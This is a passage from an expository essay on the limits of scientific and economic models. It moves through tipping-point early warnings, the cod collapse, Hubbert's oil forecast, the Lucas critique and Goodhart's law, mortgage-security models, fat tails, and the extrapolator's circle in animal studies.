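Bringing $r$ back to 0.3 doesn't undo the jump, because the upper state remains stable until $r$ falls below −0.385. Ecologists call this dependence on history *hysteresis*, and it is a large part of why they want warning before a jump.

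The average state of the lake gives little warning, but its response to small disturbances might give one. If something pushes the lake a small distance $y$ from its steady state $x^*$, putting $x = x^* + y$ into the equation and dropping the tiny terms leaves

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -\alpha\, y, \qquad \alpha = 3x^{*2} - 1$$

The disturbance shrinks at the rate $\alpha$, which falls to zero at the threshold. Recovery therefore slows as the lake approaches the threshold, an effect known as *critical slowing down*. In a lake that weather keeps disturbing at random, slower recovery makes each reading more like the one before it. The correlation between readings a time $\Delta$ apart, called *autocorrelation*, is $e^{-\alpha\Delta}$, so it rises toward 1. Disturbances also accumulate before they fade, so the variance of the readings, which is proportional to $1/\alpha$, increases.

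| $r$ | Lower steady state | Recovery time ($1/\alpha$) | Autocorrelation ($\Delta = 0.5$) | Variance, relative to $r=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.32 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 2.1 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | 1.2 | 0.65 | 5.0 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 5.3 | 0.91 | 22 |

These *early-warning signals* appear in data from the old regime, and people can look for them without knowing the equation, which explains the excitement about them. But the largest increases come very late, and a disturbance may tip a real system before then. At $r = 0$ a disturbance has to move the lake by 1.00 to tip it into the upper state, but at $r = 0.3$ a push of 0.45 is enough.

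*From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) lists the method's assumptions. The system must be drifting slowly toward a threshold of this general kind, and the random disturbances must be small and simple. The data must be good and frequent, and the drift must keep the same direction long enough to extrapolate. A single large shock can tip a system with no slowing down beforehand, and so can a change too fast for the system to keep up with. The researchers add that it is often unclear how to check whether a particular system meets the conditions.

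### How well the warnings have worked

Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, found 229 papers that had looked for warning signals in real data. Of these, 67.8 percent reported success, 3.4 percent reported failure, and the rest were mixed or inconclusive. Dakos and colleagues advise caution about this success rate because journals prefer positive results, many of the systems were simple or in laboratories, and most researchers already knew that a sudden change had happened when they looked for the signal.

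Warning signs of collapse do worse in tests that include systems that did not collapse. The review *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) describes a study by Burthe and colleagues of 126 long-term records of marine and freshwater species. True warnings made up 9 percent of the results for variance and 13 percent for autocorrelation, while false alarms made up about half.

In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (2023), O'Brien, Deb and colleagues tested many indicators on plankton records from nine lakes, and most did no better than chance. One version of a machine-learning method correctly flagged 92 percent of the monthly records that were approaching a threshold, but it also flagged 80 percent of those that were not. Because the study had 44 records approaching a threshold and 242 that were not, only about 17 percent of the alarms would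 be right, compared with 15 percent for records picked at random.

Some of these failures do not count against the theory. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that many of the abrupt changes in the lakes they studied did not involve a threshold like the one in the equation, so there was no reason to expect the signal. But a lake manager doesn't know beforehand which kind of change is coming. Recovery can also slow before a smooth, reversible change. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) describes systems in which recovery speeds up before the jump.

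A study of beehives shows more clearly that the theory can hold without being useful in practice. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) shows that three models of a bee colony have a threshold at which the healthy state shrinks gradually to nothing instead of collapsing suddenly. The warning signals appeared in simulations, but only after about 1,600 days of readings, and a single year of data was not enough.

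They then examined temperatures from ten real hives, five of which had mites and eventually collapsed. They scored how well each indicator separated the hives that collapsed from those that survived, with 0.5 again meaning chance. With daily temperatures, variance scored 0.32 and autocorrelation 0.48. Average temperature did best, scoring 0.57 with daily temperatures and 0.66 with readings every 20 minutes. Ten hives are too few to rank the indicators confidently, but the signals also rose in hives that survived.

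The method has had successes. *Time scale of resilience loss* describes an experiment in which researchers fertilized a lake to provoke an algal bloom and stopped when they saw autocorrelation rise. They knew the mechanism, controlled the cause, took frequent readings and had an untouched lake for comparison, but few managers have any of these advantages.

The large climate changes that people worry about most, such as a collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation, have no set of similar past events on which to test the method. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, concludes that the method would first need a very strong theoretical basis. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) reports that the standard indicators had no skill 200 years ahead in a large set of simulated collapses. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish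 or Amplify*, show that if people measure the wrong aspect of a complex system, stable behavior in that aspect can hide the warning signal until just before the change.

### Catch rates that stayed high while the cod disappeared

Nobody can count the fish in a sea, so fishery scientists use a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for what they want to know. A common one is the catch per hour of trawling, which they have often assumed to be proportional to the size of the stock:

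$$\frac{C}{E} = qN$$

$C$ is the catch, $E$ the fishing effort, $N$ the size of the stock and $q$ a constant. If catch rates double, scientists infer that there are twice as many fish.

In the 1980s, assessments of the cod off Newfoundland and Labrador relied partly on the catch rates of large offshore trawlers. Foreign fleets had depleted the stock before Canada extended its fishing limits to 200 miles in 1977. The high catch rates suggested that the stock was recovering well, but it was in serious trouble. The Canadian government closed the fishery in July 1992, which put about 30,000 people out of work, and kept the moratorium in place until 2024.

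Cod gather in dense groups, and trawler crews go where the fish are. The catch rate therefore reflected the density of fish where the trawlers worked. Suppose a stock of 800,000 tonnes spreads over 80,000 square kilometers, or 10 tonnes per square kilometer. If it falls to 200,000 tonnes and crowds into 15,000 square kilometers, the density rises to about 13. The stock has shrunk by three-quarters, but crews who find the fish catch a third more per hour. Better sonar and growing experience push the rate up further. George Rose and David Kulka reported in 1999 that the trawlers' catch rates had risen as the northern cod declined.

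Milder versions of this are common. In 2001, Shelton Harley, Ransom Myers and Alistair Dunn compared catch rates with research surveys for many stocks and found that catch rates typically varied as $N$ to a power of about 0.7. If a stock fell by half, its catch rate would then fall by only 38 percent.

The catch rates alone could not reveal the problem, because they measure only the product $qN$. A rising $q$ with a falling $N$ looks the same as a healthy stock. Government research surveys could have separated the two. Their ships trawled at randomly chosen places, including places where commercial crews no longer fished, and the results indicated a smaller stock than the catch rates did. But such surveys are noisy, and an unusually high result in 1986 encouraged the optimists. Inshore fishermen had also been complaining for years that their catches were falling. By 1989 the scientists had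 cut their estimate of the stock sharply and advised a limit of 125,000 tonnes, but the government allowed 235,000.

Scientists still argue about how much of the final collapse was due to overfishing rather than a sudden rise in natural deaths, perhaps from unusually cold water. If natural deaths did rise suddenly around 1991, a better proxy would have shown how small the stock was but would not have predicted the collapse.

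Proverbio and colleagues had the same problem when they used temperature as a proxy for the strength of a bee colony, since bees keep a healthy hive at about 35°C. In several hives, the temperature stayed steady from August to October while the colony weakened, and in others it dropped although the colony did not weaken.

### Hubbert's curve and the oil it left out

In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geophysicist at Shell, forecast the future of American oil production. He reasoned that output starts at zero, rises, and must return to zero when the oil runs out, and that the area under the curve has to equal all the oil that people will ever extract. He drew his first curves by hand and later used a formula that gives much the same shape:

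$$P = kQ\left(1 - \frac{Q}{Q_\infty}\right)$$

$P$ is the oil produced in a year, $Q$ is the total produced so far, $Q_\infty$ is the total that people will ever produce, and $k$ is a constant. While $Q$ is small, output grows by a fixed percentage each year. Output peaks when $Q$ reaches half of $Q_\infty$, then falls as quickly as it rose.

Hubbert calculated that U.S. oil output would peak around 1965 if the country's total recoverable oil was 150 billion barrels, and around 1970 if it was 200 billion. Output peaked in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day, and had fallen to 5 million by 2008. Few long-range economic forecasts have done as well. But he gave two dates, and people mostly remember the correct one. The peak was also about a sixth higher than he predicted, and the decline was slower.

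The forecast then failed. Companies learned to drill sideways through shale and similar dense rock and crack it with high-pressure fluid, which released oil that nobody had been able to extract at a profit. The U.S. Energy Information Administration reports in *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) that the country produced a record 13.7 million barrels a day in 2025 and averaged the same in the first half of 2026. The agency forecasts 13.8 million for the full year.

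Hubbert's forecast did not include Alaska, so total U.S. output is not quite the right comparison. EIA's *U.S. crude oil production rose in 2025, setting new record* (2026) put 2025 output from the lower 48 states, excluding the Gulf, at 11.3 million barrels a day. With a total of 200 billion barrels and a peak of 3 billion a year in 1970, the formula gives about 1.1 million barrels a day for 2025, about a tenth of that output.

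No one could have predicted this from production records. Dividing the formula by $Q$ shows that $P/Q$ should fall in a straight line as $Q$ grows and reach zero at $Q_\infty$. From the 1950s until the early 2000s, the American figures stayed fairly close to such a line, which put $Q_\infty$ at a little over 200 billion barrels, and each new year seemed to confirm the estimate. But the figures covered only oil that companies had found worth pumping with the methods and prices of the time, so they left out the oil in shale.

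Geologists knew that the shale held oil, and engineers had been fracturing wells since the 1940s. Hubbert himself wrote a classic paper with David Willis in 1957 on the mechanics of fracturing. But nobody could tell from the rock or the records that the method would one day be profitable on such a scale. Its profitability also depends on the price of oil. In a March 2026 survey, oil executives said that new wells in the two largest parts of the Permian Basin, in Texas and New Mexico, needed $63 to $69 a barrel to break even. The American benchmark price averaged $65 in 2025 and $84 in the first eight months of 2026, and the EIA attributes the region's growth to the increase.

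Shale oil is finite too, so output will surely peak and decline eventually, as defenders of Hubbert can point out. But this supports only the shape of his curve, not his forecast. The formula gives no date without a value for $Q_\infty$, which turned out to depend on technology and prices as well as geology.

### Errors that cancel

A model can also fit well because its mistakes offset each other. Oreskes and colleagues warned that modelers often cannot tell when this has happened. Suppose 40 percent of the rain and 80 percent of the snow in a valley reach the river. A modeler who doesn't know this assumes 50 percent for rain and 60 percent for snow. The flows below are in millimeters of water over the whole valley.

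| | Rain | Snow | Actual flow | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average year | 600 | 300 | 480 | 480 |
| Wet year | 800 | 400 | 640 | 640 |
| Year with less snow | 650 | 250 | 460 | 475 |
| Warmer climate | 850 | 50 | 380 | 455 |

The model overestimates the share of rain that reaches the river by 10 percentage points and underestimates the share of snow by 20, so the errors cancel when the valley gets twice as much rain as snow. As long as that ratio holds, the model would pass an out-of-sample test in both wet and dry years. In the warmer climate, total precipitation is still 900 millimeters, but most of what used to fall as snow now falls as rain. The river loses 21 percent of its flow, while the model predicts a loss of 5 percent.

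The model's 15-millimeter error in the year with less snow was a hint of the problem, but that is only about 3 percent, and errors in measuring a river can easily hide it. Checking the flow from rain and snow separately would work much better. In an average year the model gets 300 millimeters from rain and 180 from snow, when the true figure is 240 for each. A hydrologist who compared the spring melt with the autumn rains would have a good chance of noticing the error. Oreskes and colleagues' pessimism is more reasonable for a groundwater model that can be checked only against water levels.

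Calibration tends to produce errors that cancel. If a modeler has one number wrong and adjusts another until the total matches the data, the second number will be wrong by just enough to make up for the first. This makes such models hard to improve one piece at a time. If the modeler corrects only the figure for snow, the prediction for an average year rises from 480 to 540 millimeters, and the corrected model fits the record worse than the old one did.

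## Models of economies and markets, where people react

Economic models can fail in a way that models of lakes and bridges cannot, because people often act differently once they hear of a new policy or a forecast. The economist Trygve Haavelmo described the general problem in 1944, using a car as his example.

### The throttle and the road

Suppose someone drives a car along a flat, dry road and records its top speed at each position of the gas pedal. The results will fit a precise curve, which is good enough for driving at a chosen speed on that road. But the curve doesn't explain how the car works, and it may fail if the road or any part of the car changes.

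Some simplified mechanics show why. The engine pushes with a force proportional to the throttle setting $T$, the air resists with a force proportional to the square of the speed $v$, and on a hill gravity pulls back with a force $h$. The car holds a steady speed when these balance:

$$aT = bv^2 + h$$

On a flat road $h$ is zero, so $v = \sqrt{aT/b}$. A pedal position that gives 100 kilometers an hour on the flat gives only 80 on a hill where gravity cancels 36 percent of the engine's push. The flat-road curve for speed is wrong on the hill, but the rules for the engine and air resistance still hold.

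Haavelmo, borrowing a term from his colleague Ragnar Frisch, called a relation *autonomous* to the extent that it survives changes in other parts of the system. Economists also call a relation *invariant* if it stays the same when other conditions, or policies, change. Haavelmo imagined all the structures that an economy might conceivably have, and counted a relation as more autonomous if it held in more of them. The speed curve combines several relations and holds only if they all do, so it cannot be more autonomous than any of them.

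A fragile relation can hold perfectly for a long time if nothing it depends on changes. Haavelmo explained this by distinguishing a factor's *potential influence*, which is how much the outcome would change if the factor did, from its *factual influence*, which is how much of the variation in a particular set of data it accounts for. If a factor hardly moved while economists were collecting data, its factual influence is close to zero even if its potential influence is large. Economists then drop it as unnecessary, and the simpler relation breaks down when the factor moves. Haavelmo did not think any mathematical procedure could pick out the autonomous relations, because doing so takes knowledge of the subject and some intuition.

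### Lucas's argument

Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), turned a similar thought against the large statistical models that governments were using to compare policies. His argument, now called the *Lucas critique*, runs as follows:

1. The equations of such a model describe decisions, such as how much households save and what prices firms charge.
2. People's best decisions depend on what they expect, so they change when the pattern of prices, taxes or incomes that people are trying to forecast changes.
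3. A new policy changes that pattern.
4. So a new policy changes the equations, and a simulation that keeps the old equations will give the wrong answer.

Lucas called the models' success at forecasting a few quarters ahead unquestioned and expected it to improve. But he noticed that forecasters kept their equations accurate partly by adjusting them. If an equation had predicted too high for several quarters, they lowered its constant. A forecasting record that depends on such adjustments is not evidence that the equations would stay the same under a different policy.

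His main target was the Phillips curve, the tendency of inflation to be higher when unemployment is low. Suppose that inflation $\pi$ follows

$$\pi = \pi^e + \tfrac12\,(5 - u)$$

where $\pi^e$ is the inflation that people expect and $u$ is unemployment, both in percent. An economist has data only from years in which people expected no inflation. In those data, 3 percent unemployment always goes with 1 percent inflation, which looks like a bargain, so the government decides to hold unemployment at 3 percent. If people expect each year whatever inflation was the year before, this happens:

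| Year | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Forecast from the old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| 10 | 9% | 10% | 1% |

The forecast is right in the first year, but inflation then rises by a point every year. Once inflation reaches 10 percent, letting unemployment return to 5 percent would only keep inflation from rising further. Eliminating inflation would take ten years of 7 percent unemployment.

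Something like this happened in the United States. Unemployment stayed below 4 percent from 1966 to 1969, while inflation rose from under 2 percent in 1965 to over 5 percent in 1969. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued in the late 1960s that this trade-off would not last. In 1975 unemployment and inflation were both above 8 percent, though the price of oil was a major cause.

An economist could try to repair the model by adding last year's inflation, but by Lucas's argument the new equation would be no more reliable. People use last year's rate as a guide only while it predicts inflation well, and they would have reason to stop if a central bank consistently kept inflation at 2 percent. If people understood the government's plan from the start and always predicted inflation correctly, $\pi^e$ would equal $\pi$ and unemployment would have to be 5 percent, so the government could not hold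 it at 3 percent.

The same reasoning applies to taxes. Economists had estimated how much more equipment companies would want if they got a tax credit for buying it, assuming that companies thought the credit was permanent. But a company that expects the credit to disappear next year has an extra reason to buy now. Lucas calculated the effect of a credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one. With a cost of capital of 14 percent and equipment that wears out at 15 percent a year, the credit raised the stock of equipment companies wanted by about 4.5 times as much as the usual method predicted. He thought that allowing for delays would lower the figure somewhat.

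The argument shows that a new policy will change the equations, but not by how much. The change ought to be large for the tax credit, because a temporary credit is meant to make people hurry. For other policies, it might be too small to notice.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". This is now called *Goodhart's law*, and people often confuse it with the Lucas critique. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

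Goodhart was thinking of the money supply. The Bank of England had found a fairly stable relation between it and interest rates, and after a 1971 banking reform the Bank expected to use that relation to control the money supply. But banks were now competing for deposits, and companies could sometimes make a profit by borrowing from one bank and depositing the money in another. This raised the official measure of money without anyone spending more, and the measure grew by more than 20 percent a year in 1972 and 1973.

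Goodhart's law concerns the link between an indicator and the thing it indicates, which can break even when nobody forms expectations. Holding a match under a thermometer raises the reading but does not warm the room. The Lucas critique concerns how a policy changes people's decisions, and it applies even without an indicator or target, as the tax credit shows. The two are easy to confuse because a government that tries to exploit the Phillips curve runs into both at once. The cod catch rates of the 1980s were an example of neither, and they misled scientists although nobody was trying to raise them for appearance's sake.

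### Testing the critique

Many of the Keynesian economists who had built the models that Lucas attacked accepted his logic but doubted that it mattered in practice. They responded with statistical studies of whether equations really had shifted, as *Reacting to the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues) describes. Two decades later, *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (Ericsson and Irons, 1995) reviewed the articles that cited Lucas and found virtually no evidence for the critique. It also reported tests that counted against the critique for particular relations, including the demand for money in Britain.

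In October 1979 the Federal Reserve, under its new chairman Paul Volcker, changed how it set interest rates and began a determined attack on inflation. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, used this change to test several small models of the American economy. They fitted the models to data from 1966 up to the change, then compared each model's predictions with what happened through 1997.

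One model was backward-looking, much like those Lucas had criticized, and predicted inflation and output from their own recent values. Its predictions for the years after 1979 had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the actual figures. Even if its equations had not changed, a shift as large as the one in the data would have appeared by chance about one time in three. The other models, in which people look ahead and plan rationally, were of the kind economists had developed in response to Lucas, and they did far worse. In the simplest, predicted inflation tended to fall when actual inflation rose, and the statistical evidence that its equations had shifted was overwhelming.

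This is good evidence that writing rational expectations into a model does not make it reliable, but weaker evidence that backward-looking models are safe for choosing policies. The models were tested only on predictions one quarter ahead, and inflation usually changes little from one quarter to the next, so a model can do well on such a test and still be wrong about the long run. Lucas had already accepted that the old models were good at short forecasts. Estrella and Fuhrer also found that none of the models was stable over the whole period when they let the date of the break vary and allowed the Federal Reserve's behavior to shift.

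Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, asked whether the usual tests could have detected a shift. They simulated an economy in which people look ahead and the central bank becomes much tougher on inflation, so the critique was true by construction. Standard tests often missed the break. The tests assume that an equation's random errors are as large after the change as before, but the tougher policy also made the simulated economy less volatile. After allowing for this, Lubik and Surico found breaks in both the simulated and the real American data. In Mayo's terms, many earlier studies had not severely tested whether the equations were stable.

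The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Estrella and Fuhrer saw the critique as a warning to test every model for stability, and they cautioned that a model that has survived past policy changes may not survive a new one.

### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

The next large test came with the pandemic. In December 2021 the typical forecast among Federal Reserve policymakers was for 2.6 percent inflation in 2022, and it turned out to be nearly 6. The Bank of England predicted in November 2021 that British inflation would peak at about 5 percent the following April. It reached 9 percent that April and 11.1 percent in October.

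The former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2024. He criticized its main model and outdated software, but found that other central banks and private forecasters had made similar mistakes, and that large errors were probably inevitable in the circumstances. In a 2023 study of American inflation, Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard attributed most of the initial surge to energy and food prices and to shortages of goods such as cars. The forecasting errors are little evidence for or against the Lucas critique, which concerns changes of policy, not unforeseen shocks.

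The way inflation came down is more informative. In the earlier formula, if expected inflation is 2 percent and unemployment is 5 percent, a one-year shock of 5 points raises inflation to 7 percent. If people still expect 2 percent, inflation returns to 2 percent the next year. If they expect last year's rate, inflation stays at 7 percent until high unemployment pushes it down, and getting back to 2 percent would take, for example, five years of 7 percent unemployment.

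In June 2022 the economist Larry Summers said that containing inflation would take five years of 6 percent unemployment, two years of 7.5 percent or one year of 10 percent. Measured from 5 percent, each option adds up to five extra percentage points of unemployment for one year, as in a model where people base their inflation expectations on past inflation. But American consumer price inflation fell from 9.1 percent in June 2022 to 3.4 percent in December 2023, while unemployment stayed below 4 percent.

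The quick fall in inflation without a slump is some evidence against the view that backward-looking equations are stable enough. In the equation that Estrella and Fuhrer fitted to data from 1966 to 1997, the weights on the previous four quarters of inflation add up to 0.98, so a rise that lasted a year would have faded very slowly without a slump. A natural explanation is that decades of low inflation had taught people to expect it to return to about 2 percent, which is the kind of change Lucas had in mind. But energy prices also fell and the shortages ended, which would have lowered inflation whatever people expected. It is hard to tell from a single episode how much each contributed.

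### Slices of mortgages

Models of mortgage securities had to predict the behavior of millions of borrowers and the lenders who approved them. Before 2008, banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the payments in slices. The owners of the bottom slice took the first losses, and the owners of the top slice lost money only if defaults wiped out every slice below theirs. The top slice could therefore be quite safe even if many of the loans were risky, as long as they did not all default together.

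A formula that the mathematician Oldrich Vasicek derived in the late 1980s shows how much depends on that condition. Each borrower defaults if a bell-shaped random quantity falls below a threshold, and the quantity mixes the borrower's own luck with a factor that everyone shares, such as the state of the economy. For a very large pool of equal loans, the chance that the share in default exceeds $x$ is

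$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p) - \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\Phi^{-1}(x)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the chance that any one borrower defaults, $\rho$ is the correlation between borrowers, and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve quantity is less than $z$. Suppose that the top slice starts to lose money when more than 20 percent of the loans default:

| Correlation | Chance of loss if 5% of borrowers are expected to default | Chance of loss if 15% are |
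|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01% | 17% |
| 0.10 | 0.4% | 23% |
| 0.20 | 2.3% | 26% |
| 0.30 | 4.3% | 27% |

If defaults are expected to be rare, the top slice is almost perfectly safe when the correlation between defaults is low and hundreds of times riskier when it is higher. If the expected default rate triples, the slice is dangerous at any correlation.

Both numbers depended on house prices, because a borrower who gets into trouble while prices are rising can sell the house or refinance. Prices had fallen in some places, such as Texas in the 1980s, but they had not fallen far nationwide since the 1930s. In Haavelmo's terms, national house prices had a huge potential influence on defaults but almost no factual influence in the data. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, reported in 2011 that the rating agency Moody's used a model that gave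 little weight to a sharp national fall, even as prices reached unprecedented heights. Prices then fell by roughly a quarter, and 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's had rated triple-A, its top grade, in 2006 were later downgraded.

The lenders had changed too. The default statistics came largely from years when lenders kept more of the loans they made and had a reason to look closely at borrowers. When they could sell nearly every loan, they looked less closely. Uday Rajan, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig tested this in *The Failure of Models that Predict Failure*. Consistent with the Lucas critique, they found that a model fitted to a period when lenders sold few loans systematically underpredicted defaults once selling became common, most of all for borrowers whose risks did not show up in a credit score.

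Goodhart's law also applied. Some investors could buy only highly rated securities, so banks wanted the top grade for as much of each pool as possible. The rating agencies made their models available, so bankers could adjust a pool until it just passed. Banks also combined the lower slices of many pools into new pools, called collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), and obtained top ratings for most of each one. This was safe only if the lower slices failed at different times, but a national fall in house prices would hit nearly all of them at once.

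### The formula and the people who used it

The best-known account of this, *Recipe for Disaster* (Salmon, 2009), blames a single equation, which Wired magazine called "The Formula That Killed Wall Street". David X. Li, a mathematician working in banking, had given the industry a quick way to estimate whether debts would default together. Salmon wrote that the formula became so entrenched, and made people so much money, that they largely ignored warnings about its limits.

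The formula is a *Gaussian copula*, a way of combining separate probabilities into a joint one using the correlations of the bell curve. Li borrowed the idea from insurance, where actuaries had used copulas to allow for "broken heart" syndrome, the tendency of one spouse to die soon after the other. They found that allowing for it lowered the value of a joint pension by about 5 percent. Li treated the default of a company like the death of a spouse.

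In *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spears (2013) drew on 114 interviews with people in the market, 29 of them with modelers. They found a family of models instead of one formula, beginning with Vasicek's work and later including Li's. The modelers had very little data for estimating correlations, and Vasicek had simply chosen the most familiar mathematical form. Many modelers freely criticized the models' faults. Interviewers often hear such criticism after a disaster, but eight of the 29 interviews took place before the crisis.

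According to MacKenzie and Spears, the banks kept using the models because they were useful in other ways. Traders at different banks could agree on prices if they used the same model. An accepted model also let a trader record a deal's expected profit on the first day, and that profit counted toward a bonus. In *Quants, Models, and the Blame Game* (2012), the data scientist Cathy O'Neil welcomed their attention to the pressures on modelers inside investment banks, which she thought too few people noticed.

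The table above is also evidence against the claim that a single formula caused the crash. With a correlation of 0.30, the same equation gives about a one in 23 chance of loss on the top slice, which is far too high for a top rating. Users who entered pessimistic numbers would have seen the danger. The formula helped the market grow by making complicated securities easy to price, so it had some part in the crash. But a better equation with the same optimistic assumptions about house prices would have produced much the same ratings.

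### Twenty-five standard deviations

In August 2007 David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, told reporters that the bank was "seeing things that were 25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". He was explaining why GEO, a Goldman hedge fund that traded by computer model, had lost 27 percent of its value since January, though people often quote him as if he were talking about mortgage models. A standard deviation measures the usual size of a fund's daily gains and losses.

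Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, calculated what the remark would mean if daily losses followed a bell curve. A loss of five standard deviations or more would occur about once in 14,000 years, and one of eight would probably not have happened since the Big Bang. A loss of 25 standard deviations would occur once in about $1.3 \times 10^{135}$ years. Several commentators had estimated that such a loss would occur once in 100,000 years.

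Dowd and colleagues dismissed the defense that real losses have *fat tails*, meaning that extreme losses are much more common than a bell curve implies. They thought that even moving the decimal point a hundred places would make no practical difference. They underestimated the effect of fat tails. Statisticians often model daily market returns using Student's $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom. Under that distribution, a loss of 25 standard deviations is rare but plausible, occurring about once in 300 years.

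When a fund suffers a loss that its model treats as nearly impossible, the loss is better evidence that the model is wrong than that the fund was unlucky. Nassim Taleb makes this argument in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) about Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998 and whose partners spoke of a ten-standard-deviation event. The chance of such an event is about 1 in $10^{23}$ on a bell curve and 1 in 203 on the fat-tailed curve he uses for comparison. By Bayes's theorem, even someone who had thought the bell curve a billion times more likely than the fat-tailed one should reject it after seeing one such event.

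Fat tails describe the size of such losses but don't explain them. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo concluded in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* that many funds had probably been holding similar shares that week because they used similar models. When one large fund sold in a hurry, prices moved against the others, and they had to sell too. The funds had estimated their risk using data mostly from years when less money was following the same strategies, so the data gave little idea of what would happen when many funds sold at once.

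## Extending a model to conditions it was not tested in

*Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) distinguishes *weather-like* tasks, in which people can repeatedly check a model's forecasts against the outcome, from *climate-like* tasks, in which the answer comes too late to help. The funds that lost money in August 2007 found out within days that their risk models were wrong, but engineers who use a model to choose a site for nuclear waste will never find out whether it was right, because the waste stays dangerous for thousands of years.

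A weather model that runs every six hours for five years gives its users about 7,300 forecasts to compare with the weather that followed. They learn how accurate it is a day ahead and a week ahead, in winter and in summer, and how far ahead its forecasts stop being useful. They know that a forecast for a year ahead would be a worse guide than the temperatures on record for that time of year, even though the model can produce one.

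Forecasting tomorrow's oil price is also weather-like. Forecasting the hottest day of 2099, or what would happen to the euro if Greece stopped using it, is climate-like. Thompson and Smith also count year-ahead forecasts of economic growth as climate-like, because the economy and the models change before anyone has collected many comparable results. Smith (2014), in *Clarity before Consensus*, adds reactor safety, waste disposal and vehicle crashworthiness.

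Car crash prediction is a borderline case, since carmakers can crash as many cars as they can afford. Paying for tests can sometimes make a task less like climate prediction and more like weather forecasting, where predictions are regularly checked against results. Nobody can test the climate of 2100 in advance, but NASA could have fired large blocks of foam at a wing panel before Columbia's last flight instead of after it.

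Even after thousands of a model's forecasts have been checked, there may still be what Thompson and Smith call a Big Surprise, an event that the model cannot produce. Many central banks used economic models with no financial sector, so those models may have been unable to produce a banking collapse like that of 2007 and 2008.

When people cannot test a model in the conditions where they need it, they usually argue that those conditions resemble ones they have tested, but this argument has its own difficulty.

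### The extrapolator's circle

Toxicologists feed a chemical to rats to learn whether it causes cancer in people. The result is a good guide only if the chemical acts in people much as it does in rats. But checking this seems to require already knowing how the chemical acts in people, which would make the rat study unnecessary. Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks pressed this objection against animal research in the 1990s, and philosophers now call it the *extrapolator's circle*.

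The extrapolator's circle can arise with any model that stands in for something else. Khosrowi (2019) gives a general version in *Extrapolation of causal effects*. Suppose an experiment in population A shows that X causes Y by way of Z. To check that the same happens in population B, a researcher could look for evidence there that X causes Z and that Z causes Y. But finding both would already show that X causes Y in population B, making the experiment in A redundant.

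This worry differs from Hume's. Norton answers Hume by saying that facts about the subject justify each inference, but the reasoning is circular when those facts include the conclusion.

### Comparing only the stages that matter

Daniel Steel proposed a way out in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. Researchers can learn enough about the target to justify the extrapolation, he argued, without learning so much that they no longer need it. His method, *comparative process tracing*, has three steps:

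1. Work out the mechanism in the animal, stage by stage.
2. Use knowledge of related species to identify the stages at which people are likely to differ from the animal.
3. Compare people with the animal only at those stages. If everything that happens early has to act through one later stage, compare only the later stage.

Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison from a mold that grows on stored peanuts and corn. Tiny amounts give rats liver cancer, while adult mice are highly resistant. Liver cancer was also common among people who ate contaminated food, but many of them had hepatitis B, another major cause of liver cancer.

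Liver enzymes turn aflatoxin into a compound that attaches to DNA and damages it. Mice have an enzyme that neutralizes most of this compound before it can reach DNA. If people were protected in the same way, or at some other early stage, their DNA would show little of this damage. But researchers found aflatoxin attached to DNA in people who had eaten it.

Khosrowi writes the mechanism as a chain:

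$$C \to X \to A \to Z \to B \to E \to Y$$

$C$ is exposure to the poison, $Y$ is cancer, and the letters between them are stages in how the body handles the poison. Suppose that people and animals are most likely to differ at $Z$ and $E$, and that exposure can affect cancer only through $E$. If exposure changes $E$ in people, then no difference at $Z$, or anywhere else before $E$, has blocked the effect, so there is no need to examine those stages.

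The method supports the claim that aflatoxin can cause liver cancer in people, but it does not predict how many cases to expect. Researchers still have to assume that the last step, from $E$ to $Y$, works in people as it does in animals.

### Objections to Steel

The philosopher Julian Reiss questioned in 2010 whether the aflatoxin case escapes the circle. One reason for doubt is that most of the support seems to come from the evidence in people. If exposure damages human DNA, and everyone already believes that damaged DNA leads to tumors, the rat experiments may add little. But even if the crucial observation came from people, researchers would hardly have known which damage to look for, or that it was a step toward cancer, without the animal experiments.

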